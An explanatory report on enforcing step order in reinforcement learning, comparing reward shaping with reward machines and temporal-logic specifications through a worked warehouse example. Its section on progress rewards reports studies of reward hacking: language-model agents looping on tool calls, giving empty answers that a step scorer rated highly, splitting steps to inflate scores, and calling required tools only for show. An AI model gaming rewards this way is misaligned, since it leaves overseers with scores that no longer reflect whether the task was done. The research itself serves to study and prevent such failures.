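# Specifying ordered sub-goals and temporal-logic tasks in reinforcement learning, compared with reward shaping

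## What it means to require steps in order

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Robots can learn to walk this way.

Many tasks require steps in a particular order. A cook washes lettuce before serving it, and a warehouse checks a parcel before shipping it. An agent that does the steps in the wrong order has usually failed. Most of the difficulty in teaching an order arises because rewards arrive one time step at a time, while whether the order was followed depends on the agent's whole history. Designers can deal with this in two broad ways. They can add rewards for the separate steps and try to set them so that the right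 order gives the highest total reward, or they can write the order as an explicit specification and build the training signal from that.

### The basic concepts in one small warehouse

The running example was invented for this report and is small enough to check by hand. A warehouse agent must inspect an item (event a) before shipping it (event b). The warehouse is a corridor of six cells.

| Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
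|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scanner (a) | | start | | | loading dock (b) |

The agent starts in cell 2 holding the item and moves one cell left or right on each step (from cell 0 it can only go right). Entering cell 0 inspects the item. Entering cell 5 ships it, inspected or not, and ends the attempt.

Researchers describe a setting like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. Here the states are the six cells, the actions are left and right, and every move succeeds. If a wheel slipped one time in ten, a move would succeed with probability 0.9 and fail with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the usual definition, the reward also depends only on the current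 state, the action and the next state. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at first and has to find out by acting.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin in every cell".

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward received $t$ steps after the start is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discounted return of a run is the sum of these weighted rewards, and the agent looks for a policy with the highest expected return. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for any item shipped at the dock, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Going straight to the dock takes three steps and gives a return of $0.9^3$, about 0.73. Going to the scanner first takes seven steps (two left, five right) and gives a return of $0.9^7$, about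 0.48. The best policy under this reward skips the inspection because the reward doesn't depend on it.

To specify an order, a designer needs names for events and a way of detecting them. A labelling function gives the set of named events that hold at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses an office where the agent fetches coffee; its labelling function outputs "coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee's location and "office" when it reaches the office. The sequence of labels from one run is its trace. In the corridor, the direct trip has the trace "nothing, nothing, b", and the trip by way of the scanner has "nothing, a, nothing, nothing, nothing, nothing, b". A specification divides traces into those that satisfy the task and those that don't. Here a trace satisfies the task if b occurs at some step after a, so an agent that wanders forever without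 shipping anything also fails.

Errors in the labels carry over to everything built on them. If the scanner registers an inspection when the agent holds up an empty box, the trace shows the steps in the correct order even though the item has not been inspected. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the event detectors work perfectly, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many real problems.

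A policy's satisfaction probability is the chance that a run of it satisfies the specification. This is 0 for "always go right" and 0.6 for the coin-tossing policy. A fair random walk from cell 2 has a 0.6 chance of reaching cell 0 before cell 5, and once it has touched the scanner, it will eventually reach the dock.

The correct behaviour, going left to the scanner and then right to the dock, has a satisfaction probability of 1. But it isn't a policy in the sense just given, because it goes left from cell 2 on the first visit and right on the second, and the state is "cell 2" both times. No rule that looks only at the current cell can do as well, so the agent needs some memory. If such a rule ever ships an inspected item, it must have some chance of getting from cell 2 to the dock without touching the scanner, and it has that same chance at the start, before any inspection.

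The reward also needs memory. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of travelling from a state s to a state t and then back to s. The right reward along the way depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on, but a reward based only on the current state and action cannot reflect that.

### Three senses of "enforcing the order"

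People can mean quite different things when they say a method "enforces" an order, and giving each meaning its own name clears up much of the confusion.

An order is enforced in the reward when following it earns the highest return. This depends on the reward function and the environment, so it can be true before any training. If the dock gives a reward of 1 only for inspected items, the trip via the scanner still returns 0.48, the direct trip now returns 0, and no other run returns more than 0.48.

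An order is enforced in the policy when the trained agent is highly likely to follow it. The probability that the agent follows the order is called the satisfaction probability, and how high it must be depends on the job. If a warehouse ships 10,000 items a day and its policy inspects items before shipping them 99 per cent of the time, about 100 items a day go out uninspected.

A system enforces the order of steps when it makes violations impossible, whatever the agent has learned. For example, a lock on the dock door might open only after the scanner has fired.

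None of these implies the others. The reward can favour the right order while the policy ignores it, for example because training stopped too early or because the agent sees only its current cell. The policy can also follow the order when the reward doesn't depend on it. If the scanner is in cell 3, on the way to the dock, an agent that earns 1 for shipping anything will inspect every item it ships. It complies only because of where the scanner is, and stops when somebody moves the scanner back. The lock enforces the order but doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job. It raises the coin-tossing agent from 0.6 to 1, because that agent now can't leave without passing the scanner and will eventually find both places. But the agent that always goes right stays at the locked door forever.

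The senses also differ in when they apply. Enforcement in the policy concerns behavior at the end of training, but an agent has to try things before then. In their course slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan point out that a learning agent will try all possible actions, including unsafe ones, which is fine in simulation but not in a real building. They add that some methods support safety guarantees that hold even during learning, which are guarantees in the system. Writing a specification down does not by itself guarantee that the policy conforms to it. Someone must also show that the training signal built from the specification has the right optimum, that training got near that optimum, and that the optimum itself complies often enough. Alechina and Logan list guaranteed conformance among the benefits of declarative specifications, which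 is too strong as a general statement.

### Specifying the task and guiding the learner

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that reward engineering conflates task specification, which is deciding what the agent should accomplish, with reward shaping, which is choosing rewards that will lead a learner there in reasonable time. Their example is also a warehouse robot, one that carries boxes between locations without collisions. Its designer has to decide when to give rewards, how large the reward for a good movement should be relative to the penalty for a collision, and how finely to grade progress. Each decision affects both how fast the robot learns and what it ends up doing.

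Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for entering the scanner's cell in the corridor. The designer might mean that an inspection is worth half a shipment, or might only be hinting that the scanner matters. The learner can't distinguish these intentions because both produce the same number, and the agent maximises the total.

Alechina and Logan describe a boat-racing game in which this goes wrong. The agent is supposed to sail around a course. It receives a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a small negative reward for moving the wrong way round. It learns to go back and forth over one arrow tile and makes no progress around the course. The arrow rewards were meant to guide the boat around the course, but the agent's objective was only to maximize total reward.

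Designers commonly conflate defining the task with guiding the agent, but they can separate the two using rewards alone. One way is to give a reward of 1 at the end of a run that satisfies the specification and nothing otherwise. For tasks with a fixed time limit, Jothimurugan and colleagues use this construction to show that a policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the specification. However, the agent gets no useful feedback until it happens to complete the whole sequence, and Alechina and Logan warn that this typically takes a very large number of trials, if the agent learns the task at all. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards in a restricted way that leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, also keeps guidance from altering the task.

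An agent given a specification still needs guidance, but the specification defines success separately, so a designer can rework the hints as often as necessary and still check the result against the same standard. Under some conditions, the specification itself can also carry hints. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, 2026) presents AutoSpec, a tool that rewrites a specification to give the learner more direction, with a proof that any run satisfying the refined version also satisfies the original. The refined version may reject some runs that the original would have accepted, so the added guidance can still rule out some acceptable solutions.

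Suguman Bansal, who co-wrote the tutorial, notes that logical specifications also make it easier to test and verify what an agent has learned. In the first version of the corridor, where reaching the dock earns the reward with or without inspection, the agent that skips inspection gets a return of 0.73 and the one that inspects gets 0.48. Someone comparing returns would therefore pick the wrong agent. Comparing the probability of satisfying the specification would identify the right one, since it is 0 for the agent that skips inspection and 1 for the agent that inspects.

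The statement can itself be wrong or incomplete. "Inspect, then ship" does not rule out dropping the item on the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that rewards can have the same flaw, since a designer may forget to penalise some undesirable change and the agent may find unintended ways to score. They say that their own reward machines, which are automata that output rewards, do not in general solve this.

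### Where the idea came from

The two halves of the subject, lists of sub-goals and temporal logic, grew up separately.

Singh (1992), in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*, studied agents that face "composite" tasks, which are made of simpler tasks in a fixed order. In one, a simulated robot in an eight-by-eight grid had to visit A, then B and then C. It received a penalty of 0.05 for every move and a reward of 1 only when it had finished the whole task. Singh was mainly interested in reusing skills. Separate modules learned the simple tasks, and another module had to learn which skill to use when, without seeing the list of sub-tasks. Singh also observes that a composite task is not an MDP over grid positions, because the reward depends on which sub-task is current. Adding one bit of memory per sub-task to the state fixes this. Each bit is set when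 the robot first reaches that sub-task's goal.

For inspect-then-ship, one such bit is all the memory the agent needs. Longer lists need more care, because the bits record which sub-goals the robot has reached but not the order in which it reached them. Taken literally, Singh's definition would give the final reward to a robot that went to B, then A, then C, since all three bits are on when it arrives at C. The robot did follow the listed order in the trial Singh reports. Still, requiring all earlier steps to be done before the last one is weaker than requiring every step to happen in order, and it is easy to write the weaker condition by accident.

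Temporal logic came into computer science as a way to prove programs correct. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) also covered programs, such as operating systems, that are never supposed to halt. These programs have no final output to check, so their correctness has to be about behaviour over time. Pnueli singled out two kinds of property: invariance, where something holds throughout the execution, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow at some point. The operators G ("always") and F ("eventually") express these properties, and linear temporal logic (LTL) grew from this work. Pnueli remarked that the general framework covered robot-driving programs too.

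The paper also contains an ordering requirement. If user A asks for a resource before user B does, the system should not grant it to B first. Pnueli mentions this as an example of a property more complex than invariance and eventuality, but concentrates on those two.

Toro Icarte and colleagues trace the use of temporal-logic languages to reward agents in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model environments governed by chance, back to 1996. Learning methods came later. In *Temporal Logic Motion Control using Actor-Critic Methods*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2012) used sample paths to improve the policy of a robot with noisy sensors and actuators and a temporal-logic task, because computing every transition probability for a large environment was usually infeasible. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) turned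 an LTL formula into rewards for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities in advance. They proved that, with suitable settings, maximising those rewards finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one, if any such policy exists. In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) gave an algorithm that finds, with high confidence, a policy close to the best achievable satisfaction probability over a finite time horizon.

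Pnueli asked whether every possible execution of a program has a given property. A robot whose wheels slip may have no policy that guarantees such a property, so later researchers asked how likely a policy is to satisfy it and how close a learner can get to the maximum probability.

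## Enforcing order with added rewards

The simplest way to get an agent to inspect an item before shipping it is to add a reward for each inspection. In a small enough warehouse, one can calculate which behaviour earns the most total reward for every possible size of this bonus.

### A bonus for every inspection

An open floor now replaces the corridor. The loading dock is four cells east of the start, and the scanner is one cell east and two cells north of the start. The agent moves one cell per step in any of the four compass directions. Shipping gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, whether or not the agent has inspected the item, and the discount factor is still 0.9. The agent receives a bonus of $x$ every time it enters the scanner's cell.

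The agent can ship directly, which takes 4 steps and returns $10 \times 0.9^4 = 6.561$. It can inspect at step 3 and ship at step 8, which returns $0.9^3x + 10 \times 0.9^8$, or $0.729x + 4.305$. Or it can keep stepping off the scanner and back on forever, collecting the bonus every 2 steps from step 3. That returns $0.729x(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = 0.729x/0.19$, or $3.837x$.

| Bonus $x$ | Ship directly | Inspect once, then ship | Inspect forever |
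|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **6.561** | 5.034 | 3.837 |
| 2 | 6.561 | 5.763 | **7.674** |
| 4 | 6.561 | 7.221 | **15.347** |

Inspecting once and then shipping never gives the highest return. It beats shipping directly only if $x$ is above 3.10, and it beats inspecting forever only if $x$ is below 1.39. The agent ships directly if $x$ is below 1.71 and inspects forever if $x$ is above 1.71, so no bonus gives the wanted behaviour. Inspecting two or ten times before shipping doesn't help, because the return then lies between the returns for inspecting once and inspecting forever.

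An agent that has just inspected the item is two steps away from another bonus, and the reward function is the same as before the first one. A bonus large enough to draw the agent away from the dock is therefore more than large enough to keep it away. Raising the reward for shipping doesn't help either, because all the cut-offs rise in proportion, so only the ratio of the bonus to the shipping reward matters.

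### Paying the bonus once

If the agent earns the bonus only for its first inspection, any $x$ above 3.10 makes inspecting before shipping the better choice. With $x = 4$, inspecting and then shipping returns 7.221, compared with 6.561 for shipping directly, and the agent gains nothing by going back to the scanner.

But this reward is no longer Markovian, because the same move into the scanner's cell earns 4 one time and nothing the next. The state needs an extra bit, like the one Singh added, to record whether the inspection has already happened, and the agent must be able to observe it.

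The threshold also depends on the floor plan. Suppose the scanner is moved to two cells east and four cells north of the start. An agent that inspects first now does so at step 6 and ships at step 12, for a return of $0.531x + 2.824$, and the bonus has to exceed 7.03. With a bonus of 4, which worked before the move, the agent now skips the inspection, although the task is the same.

Setting the bonus very high so that distance doesn't matter distorts the agent's other choices. For example, the first floor plan could include a ramp that saves one step on the way to the scanner but breaks one item in five. A broken item still earns the inspection bonus but nothing at the dock. Taking the ramp returns $0.81x + 3.826$, so the agent takes it once the bonus $x$ exceeds about 5.9. A bonus large enough for the distant scanner would therefore lead an agent with a nearby scanner to break a fifth of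 the stock.

The same bit of memory allows the simpler reward from the corridor, given at the dock only for inspected items. With a reward of 10, inspecting first gives the highest return however far away the scanner is, and taking the ramp gives a lower return than avoiding it (3.826 against 4.305). With this memory, the designer no longer has to tune a bonus to enforce the order.

### Potential-based shaping

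Looping on a bonus is an old problem in reward shaping, and there is a well-known cure for it. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding a potential-based shaping reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential function.

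The proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Let a run pass through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. As in the sums above, multiply the reward for move $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The shaping rewards then add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr)=\gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_T)-\gamma\Phi(s_0).$$

Move 1 contributes $+\gamma^2\Phi(s_1)$ and move 2 contributes $-\gamma^2\Phi(s_1)$, which cancel. The same happens along the rest of the run, leaving only the first and last terms. (Many texts leave the first reward undiscounted, which removes one factor of $\gamma$ throughout and affects no comparison.) If the run goes on forever, the term with $\gamma^{T+1}$ shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer gives the final state a potential of zero, and the term disappears. This leaves $-\gamma\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run started. Every policy's expected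 return shifts by the same constant, so the policies keep their ranking.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proves the theorem state by state instead. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action in $s$ doesn't change.

If the scanner's cell on the warehouse floor has a potential of 5 and every other cell has a potential of 0, entering the scanner's cell gives a reward of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and leaving it gives a reward of $-5$. An agent that inspects at step 3 gains $0.729 \times 4.5 = 3.28$ and loses $0.656 \times 5 = 3.28$ on the next move. Inspecting forever now returns 0, which removes the incentive to loop. But inspecting and then shipping returns 4.305, as it did with no bonus, and shipping directly still returns more, at 6.561.

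No other potential over the cells does better, because the base reward ranks skipping the inspection above doing it, and potential-based shaping preserves that ranking. Breaking the rule about the final state doesn't help. A non-zero potential at the dock only changes the reward for shipping, by the same amount on every route, so the shorter route is still better as long as the reward for shipping stays positive.

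Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make a bad policy optimal in some environment. A designer therefore needs to know more about the environment to make such a change safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their theorem by describing the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. But preserving the optimal policies doesn't help a designer impose an order that the base reward doesn't already require. If the base reward doesn't depend on inspection, for example, the added reward has to change which policy is optimal.

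The theorem is useful when the base task already includes the order. Klassen describes one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They enlarged the state to record which flags the agent has collected, and the potential could therefore depend on that record:

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected so far and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed. The formula treats the trip as five equal legs, with the agent on average halfway through the current one. The enlarged state carries the order, and the potential only tells the learner roughly how far it has to go. Researchers later applied the same idea to potentials over automaton states.

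Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is in each state, and each estimate starts from an initial guess. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial guesses already include the potential. This kind of shaping therefore helps only as a better set of initial guesses would, and a bad potential can slow learning down.

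### Ordered tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

A Markovian reward can do more than add a bonus to one cell. It can assign a different number to every move on the floor, and for some ordered tasks that is enough. On the open floor, the route to the dock by way of the scanner never crosses itself, so a designer could penalize every move off that route and the agent would follow it. But the designer has then solved the task by hand, and must do so again whenever someone moves the scanner.

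For other ordered tasks even this is impossible. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a trip from a state $s$ to a state $t$ and back. If the states are three cells in a row, $s$, $m$ and $t$, the agent must go right in $m$ on the way out and left on the way back. But any Markovian reward with discounting has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. A policy that always goes right in $m$ never returns to $s$, and one that always goes left never reaches $t$. So for every such reward, at least one optimal policy fails the task.

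A policy that chooses between the two actions in $m$ by coin toss eventually completes the trip. But if a reward makes this policy optimal, both actions in $m$ must be equally good, so "always left" is optimal too. No Markovian reward therefore makes only successful policies optimal.

Jothimurugan and colleagues' impossibility claim therefore holds when the two legs share a cell, as they do here. If the road from $s$ to $t$ were a one-way ring, the policy "keep driving" would complete the trip without memory, and a reward of 1 per move forward would teach it.

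In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the general question of whether a designer can convey a task to a learner through a Markovian reward. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of some fixed length. For each kind, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markovian reward works.

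One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going north is acceptable, and so is always going east, but switching between them is not. No Markovian reward ranks the four acceptable policies above all the others. In a smaller example with two states and two actions, the agent should take each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two policies that take the same action everywhere are also optimal.

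The policies in these examples have no memory, so the out-and-back trip falls outside them. Rankings of runs come closer to ordered tasks, and a short calculation shows the difficulty. Put the agent in a hub with room A one step to the left and room B one step to the right. A visit to A and back is worth some amount $\alpha$, and a visit to B and back is worth $\beta$. The designer wants "A then B" to score higher than "B then A", and also higher than "A then A". A second visit comes two steps later, so its value shrinks by $\gamma^2$, and the two demands are

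$$\alpha + \gamma^2\beta > \beta + \gamma^2\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha + \gamma^2\beta > \alpha + \gamma^2\alpha.$$

With $\gamma$ below 1, the first inequality requires $\alpha > \beta$ and the second requires $\beta > \alpha$. The repeatable inspection bonus created the same conflict, because a reward high enough to make the agent do A first is also high enough to make it prefer a second A to B.

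Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists, but it needs a full model of the environment. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and yet have no single reward that works in all of them.

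Later work replaced the counterexamples with exact conditions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues that a Markovian reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences meet five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard conditions for consistent choices between gambles. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, roughly requires that putting the same extra step in front of two outcomes only scales the strength of the preference between them by γ.

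"Inspect, then ship" breaks the fifth axiom because shipping is better than not shipping only after an inspection. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for three further classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

All these limits apply to rewards without memory, and a designer can avoid many of them by adding a record of progress to the state.

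### Agents that collected progress rewards

The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

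Klassen gives the example of an agent on a short road, with no discounting. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. Moving forward and then back gives a total of $2 - 1 = 1$, and the agent can repeat this forever, eventually collecting more than 100. If the added reward instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per cell toward the goal, the backward move gives $-4$ rather than $-1$, and the two moves total $-2$.

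Designers now use progress rewards to train language models, often under the name "process rewards". A second model, the process reward model, scores each step, and the trainer uses these scores alone or adds them to an outcome reward for the final result. The steps are rarely a fixed list, but as with other progress rewards, designers expect that rewarding the steps will lead the model to complete the whole task.

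The closest parallel to the agent that inspects forever comes from video editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language-model agent to edit film trailers, with tools for looking at frames and checking audio. With only an outcome reward, 0.3 per cent of test runs hit the budget limit, but adding a process reward with a fixed weight raised this to 44.1 per cent. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never committed to an edit. It made 166 tool calls per run instead of 52, and its average score fell from 0.413 to 0.334. After training update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

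The mechanism differs slightly from the one in the warehouse. Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's score with scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task. They did not add the scores up over the run, so a longer run did not earn more simply by accumulating them. They tentatively suggest that looking and reasoning helped at first, but that the agent then overused both until it ran out of budget.

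Adding up the scores for reasoning steps caused problems much sooner in *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a study of mathematical reasoning in which training on the summed scores collapsed by training step 25. The process reward model gave higher scores to reasoning steps that discussed a problem than to failed attempts to solve it, so the language model learned to discuss problems instead of solving them.

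They then replaced the sum with a minimum, so that a solution scored only as high as its worst step. Extra good steps no longer raised the score, and training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. But around training step 270, the model began to exploit the process reward model in another way, by giving empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you.", which received high scores. Supplying the correct final answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and produced their best model.

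Other studies found that models manipulated whatever the step reward counted. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into many small steps, which raised the fraction of steps marked correct. When the researchers divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that had to write critiques learned to repeat the same one, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports repetition and falling accuracy under two existing step-reward methods. Its own method, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, did not show the problem.

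An agent can also perform a required step without achieving its purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes some agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then answer from what they already believed. A record of events would still contain the search and the answer in the right order. The survey attributes such behaviour partly to sparse rewards, which leave the intermediate steps unconstrained, and lists rewards for individual tool calls among the remedies. The same failures therefore motivate both the advice to reward steps and the warnings against it.

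More detailed feedback does not help when the reward omits something the designer cares about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds, where the agent sees one reward and a hidden score measures safe behaviour. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score. More precise feedback on which actions earned the reward (finer credit assignment) did not close the gap.

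### What added rewards do well

Added rewards can make learning much faster. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained with step rewards reached the same accuracy as models rewarded only for the final answer in about 30 per cent of the training steps. Zhao and colleagues got their best results by keeping the weight of the process reward fixed for 20 updates, reducing it to zero over the next 10, and then training on the outcome alone. The average score rose to 0.447, and only 6.2 per cent of runs hit the limit.

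Nearly all of that gain came from the longest type of task, where runs took more than 60 turns and the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the three shorter types, outcome rewards alone did about as well. The schedule makes sense in the warehouse example because a bonus that disappears can lead the agent to the scanner early in training without affecting which behaviour the final reward favours. The final reward therefore has to favour the right order by itself.

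Sometimes the state the agent observes already records which steps are done. If the scanner puts a sticker the agent can see on each inspected item, then a reward of 10 for shipping an item with a sticker is an ordinary Markovian reward. The designer can add potential-based shaping rewards and needs no specification language. A one-time bonus can also be enough for a single, fixed floor plan, if somebody checks the threshold.

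Many engineers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards that can change the optimal policy. Running forwards involves no ordered sub-goals, and designers can watch the robot and adjust the rewards until its gait looks right. The same approach is riskier when an agent might skip an inspection, because the parcels that arrive look the same whether or not they were inspected.

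Shaping also works when the advice is imperfect. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) turned temporal-logic formulas into potentials. In one example, a cleaning robot earns rewards for finding rubbish and is advised to "always keep the human in view", because people tend to drop things. This advice is imperfect because rubbish also piles up in rooms where nobody is. They compared shaping with shielding, which blocks every action that would violate the formula. Shaping did no better than shielding when the advice was perfect, but when it was imperfect, the shaped learner still found the best policy, and faster than a learner with no advice, while the shielded learner could not find it.

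With reward shaping, the learner can still violate the formula, which is acceptable when the formula is only a hint. Shaping is not enough for a strict requirement such as "never ship before inspecting", because the learner will break it whenever the base reward makes that worthwhile.

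## Writing the order down precisely

The instruction "inspect, then ship" is ambiguous when an agent can ship more than once. In the corridor, entering the dock ended the run, so an agent that shipped too early could not continue. Suppose instead that the run continues after each shipment, and the agent ships one item without inspecting it, then inspects another and ships that one. An inspection came before a shipment, but an uninspected item also left the warehouse. Whether this run counts as a success depends on how the designer wrote the order down, and several natural ways of writing it would count it as one.

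Traces are easier to compare when written as strings of letters, leaving out the steps where nothing happens. The run above becomes bab, and a correct run with one item is ab. An agent that ships before inspecting produces ba, and one that inspects but never ships produces a. If neither event happens, the trace is empty.

### Lists and partial orders

The simplest notation is a list of sub-goals. A policy sketch (Andreas et al., 2017) is a string of tokens that names the sub-tasks in order. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) point out in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the tokens have no meaning, except that equal tokens stand for the same sub-task. A program can't tell from the token "get wood" when the agent has wood, so the designer has to supply the reward separately.

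A list of sub-goals becomes a specification once every name on it has a detector, but it may impose more order than the task requires. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid world based on Minecraft, in which an agent can build an iron bridge by gathering wood and iron, in either order, and taking them to a factory. Suppose the agent starts at one end of a row of cells, with the iron two cells away, the wood four and the factory five. If it picks up the iron on the way to the wood, it reaches the factory in 5 steps. With a reward of 1 for the bridge and a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 0.59. If the list puts wood first, the agent must pass the iron, get the wood, go back for the iron and then go to the factory. This takes 9 steps and gives a return of 0.39, so an agent that learns to follow the list perfectly still gets about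 a third less than it could.

A partial order avoids this. It consists of a set of steps and some pairs of the form "this one before that one". For the iron bridge, the pairs are "wood before factory" and "iron before factory", and both full orders fit them. This helps more in longer tasks. In one task from *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026), an agent must visit two red, two blue and two green objects, with red before blue and blue before green. Eight of the 720 possible orders are correct, and the partial order covers them all without listing any.

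A partial order still fixes which steps the agent takes. In the Minecraft-like world, the agent could also build a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed, but the plan for the iron bridge does not reward this. Varricchione and colleagues therefore compute every partial-order plan that reaches the goal and combine them into one "maximally permissive" reward machine. They prove that the best policy under this machine earns at least as much expected discounted reward as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan. If the high-level description of the world captures everything relevant to the goal, the best policy under the combined machine is also optimal for the task. In their experiments on three tasks, agents earned more reward with the combined machine than with machines built from single plans. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of high-level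 actions, but Varricchione and colleagues expect few plans in practice.

The method works out the order from what each action needs. A factory cannot make a bridge without wood, so wood comes first. The designer has to supply any rule that isn't physically necessary, such as inspecting a box before shipping it. Unless the designer lists "inspected" as a precondition of shipping, the shortest plan is to ship the box without inspecting it, and the maximally permissive machine will allow that.

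### A small language for robot tasks

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani designed a language called SPECTRL for designers who think of a task as a few stages plus some constraints. It has four constructs:

- "achieve p" is true of a run if the condition p holds at some step.
- "φ ensuring p" is true if the run satisfies φ and p holds at every step.
- "φ₁; φ₂" is true if one can cut the run in two so that the first piece satisfies φ₁ and the second satisfies φ₂.
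- "φ₁ or φ₂" is true if the run satisfies at least one of them.

A designer could use these to send a drone to a building site and then home, while making sure it avoids an obstacle and has fuel left. The conditions can be any yes-or-no test of the current state.

The obvious specification of the warehouse task, "achieve inspected; achieve shipped", where each condition holds at the moment of its event, accepts bab. The run can be split after the second letter into ba, which contains an inspection, and b, which contains a shipment. The semicolon doesn't restrict what else happens in the first piece. To rule out the early shipment, the designer has to attach a constraint to the first stage alone: "(achieve inspected ensuring not shipping); achieve shipped". The run bab then fails, because any first piece that contains the inspection also contains the early shipment. If the constraint covered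 both stages, no run could succeed, because the second stage requires a shipment and the constraint would forbid it.

SPECTRL has no construct for repetition, so it cannot express a rule about every shipment in an endless sequence. A designer could still write out the stages for a fixed number of shipments.

### The operators of temporal logic

Linear temporal logic can express rules about every shipment. Its formulas combine named events, such as a and b, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators that refer to later steps.

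| Formula | Name | True at step t if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a step t + 1 and φ is true there |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at step t or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ is true at step t and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at some step k, at or after t, and φ is true at every step from t up to but not including k |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at step t and at every later step |

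A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. X and U are the only basic temporal operators, and the others are defined from them. F φ means true U φ, G φ means ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. F and G include the present step. φ U ψ doesn't require φ to become false when ψ becomes true, although "until" often suggests that in English.

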